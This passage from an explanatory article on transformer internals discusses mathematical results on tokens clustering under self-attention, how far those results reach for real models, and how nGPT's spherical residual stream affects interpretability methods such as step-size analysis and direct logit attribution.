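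In three or more dimensions, the tokens converge to a single point for any β, unless they start in exceptional positions, such as two tokens at exactly opposite points. Geshkovski and colleagues take this result from earlier work and add that the tokens converge exponentially fast if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens.

If real models behaved this way, every position would end up with the same prediction. The likely explanation for why they don't is that complete collapse can take extremely long. With only two tokens at an angle φ, the equation reduces to

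dφ/dt = −2 sin φ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos φ))).

At β = 9, two tokens 10° apart approach each other at about 9° per unit of time, while two tokens 90° apart approach at about 0.014°. Nearby tokens therefore merge quickly, while distant groups barely move. In simulations with many tokens, a few clusters form early and then merge in pairs over a much longer period. A model with a limited number of layers would stop partway through this process.

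Geshkovski and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they ran ALBERT XLarge v2 on one paragraph from Wikipedia. The cosines between tokens moved towards 1 over the model's 24 layers, and running the same layer 48 times strengthened the effect. This is suggestive, but they used only a single paragraph, and ALBERT's repeated weights make it unusually similar to the theory.

They also study a version of the model in which the same constant replaces each token's softmax denominator. The tokens then follow the gradient of the sum of exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) over all pairs. The tokens cluster because this movement always increases the sum, which is largest when they all coincide.

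The proofs rest on strong simplifications. The query, key and value matrices are all the identity, there is one attention head, and every token can attend to every other. The model has no MLP layers and no information about word order. Later and earlier work relaxes some of these assumptions:

- *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) lets tokens attend only to themselves and earlier ones, as in GPT models, and proves that they still collapse to a point when the value matrix is the identity.
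- *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (2023), by the same four mathematicians, proves for fixed weights that the shape the tokens settle into depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix.
- *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) cites a proof of clustering for attention that selects only the best match.
- *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) studies how training can lead tokens out of clusters, in a model with a continuous distribution of tokens on the sphere.

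Leaving out the MLP layers is probably the most serious omission for interpretability. MLPs can move each token separately, and they produced much of the turn in trained models in the experiments described earlier. Weights that change with depth could also push tokens apart again at any layer. The theorems therefore describe how attention tends to move tokens when nothing counteracts it.

### What a spherical stream makes readable

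Some quantities that take work to measure in a Pre-Norm model are parameters of nGPT, most clearly the step sizes. In a Pre-Norm model, the size of a layer's weights doesn't show how far the layer turns the stream, because the turn also depends on the stream's length. nGPT rescales each output, which removes the effect of the weights' overall size, so the step size α measures how much of the output enters the stream.

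*nGPT* found that trained models with 24 blocks had average step sizes of 0.25 for attention and 0.37 for MLP layers, while those with 36 blocks had 0.20 and 0.32. If each layer's output were perpendicular to the stream, these steps would turn the stream by about 18° and 30° with 24 blocks, and 14° and 25° with 36. The actual turns depend on the angle between the stream and the output, which the step size α does not measure. A layer that outputs exactly the current stream changes nothing when all coordinates share one step size, however large.

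Weights are also easier to compare, because the dot product between the stream and a neuron's weight vector is always a cosine. But the features in the stream still share one scale, and confidence neurons could still work.

Direct logit attribution is harder in nGPT than in a Pre-Norm model. The final vector in a Pre-Norm model is a sum of contributions, so the method has to freeze only the last normalisation scale. nGPT renormalises the stream after every update, 48 times in a model with 24 blocks, and each time this rescales the contributions of earlier layers. It also normalises each layer's output, which makes one head's contribution depend on the other heads. Post-Norm models rescale earlier contributions too.

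*nGPT* says that the spherical representation gives valuable insights into the model's internals, but its evidence consists of statistics about weights, embeddings and step sizes. Neither *nGPT* nor *GeoNorm* traces a circuit or tests whether circuits are easier to find in its model than in an ordinary transformer. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same data and compare how well researchers can explain the same behaviour in each.

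Results from these models do not automatically apply to Pre-Norm models, where the same contribution turns a longer vector less. Describing a Pre-Norm model as movement on a sphere would require a step size that varies from token to token, whereas nGPT learns one set of step sizes per layer for all tokens.
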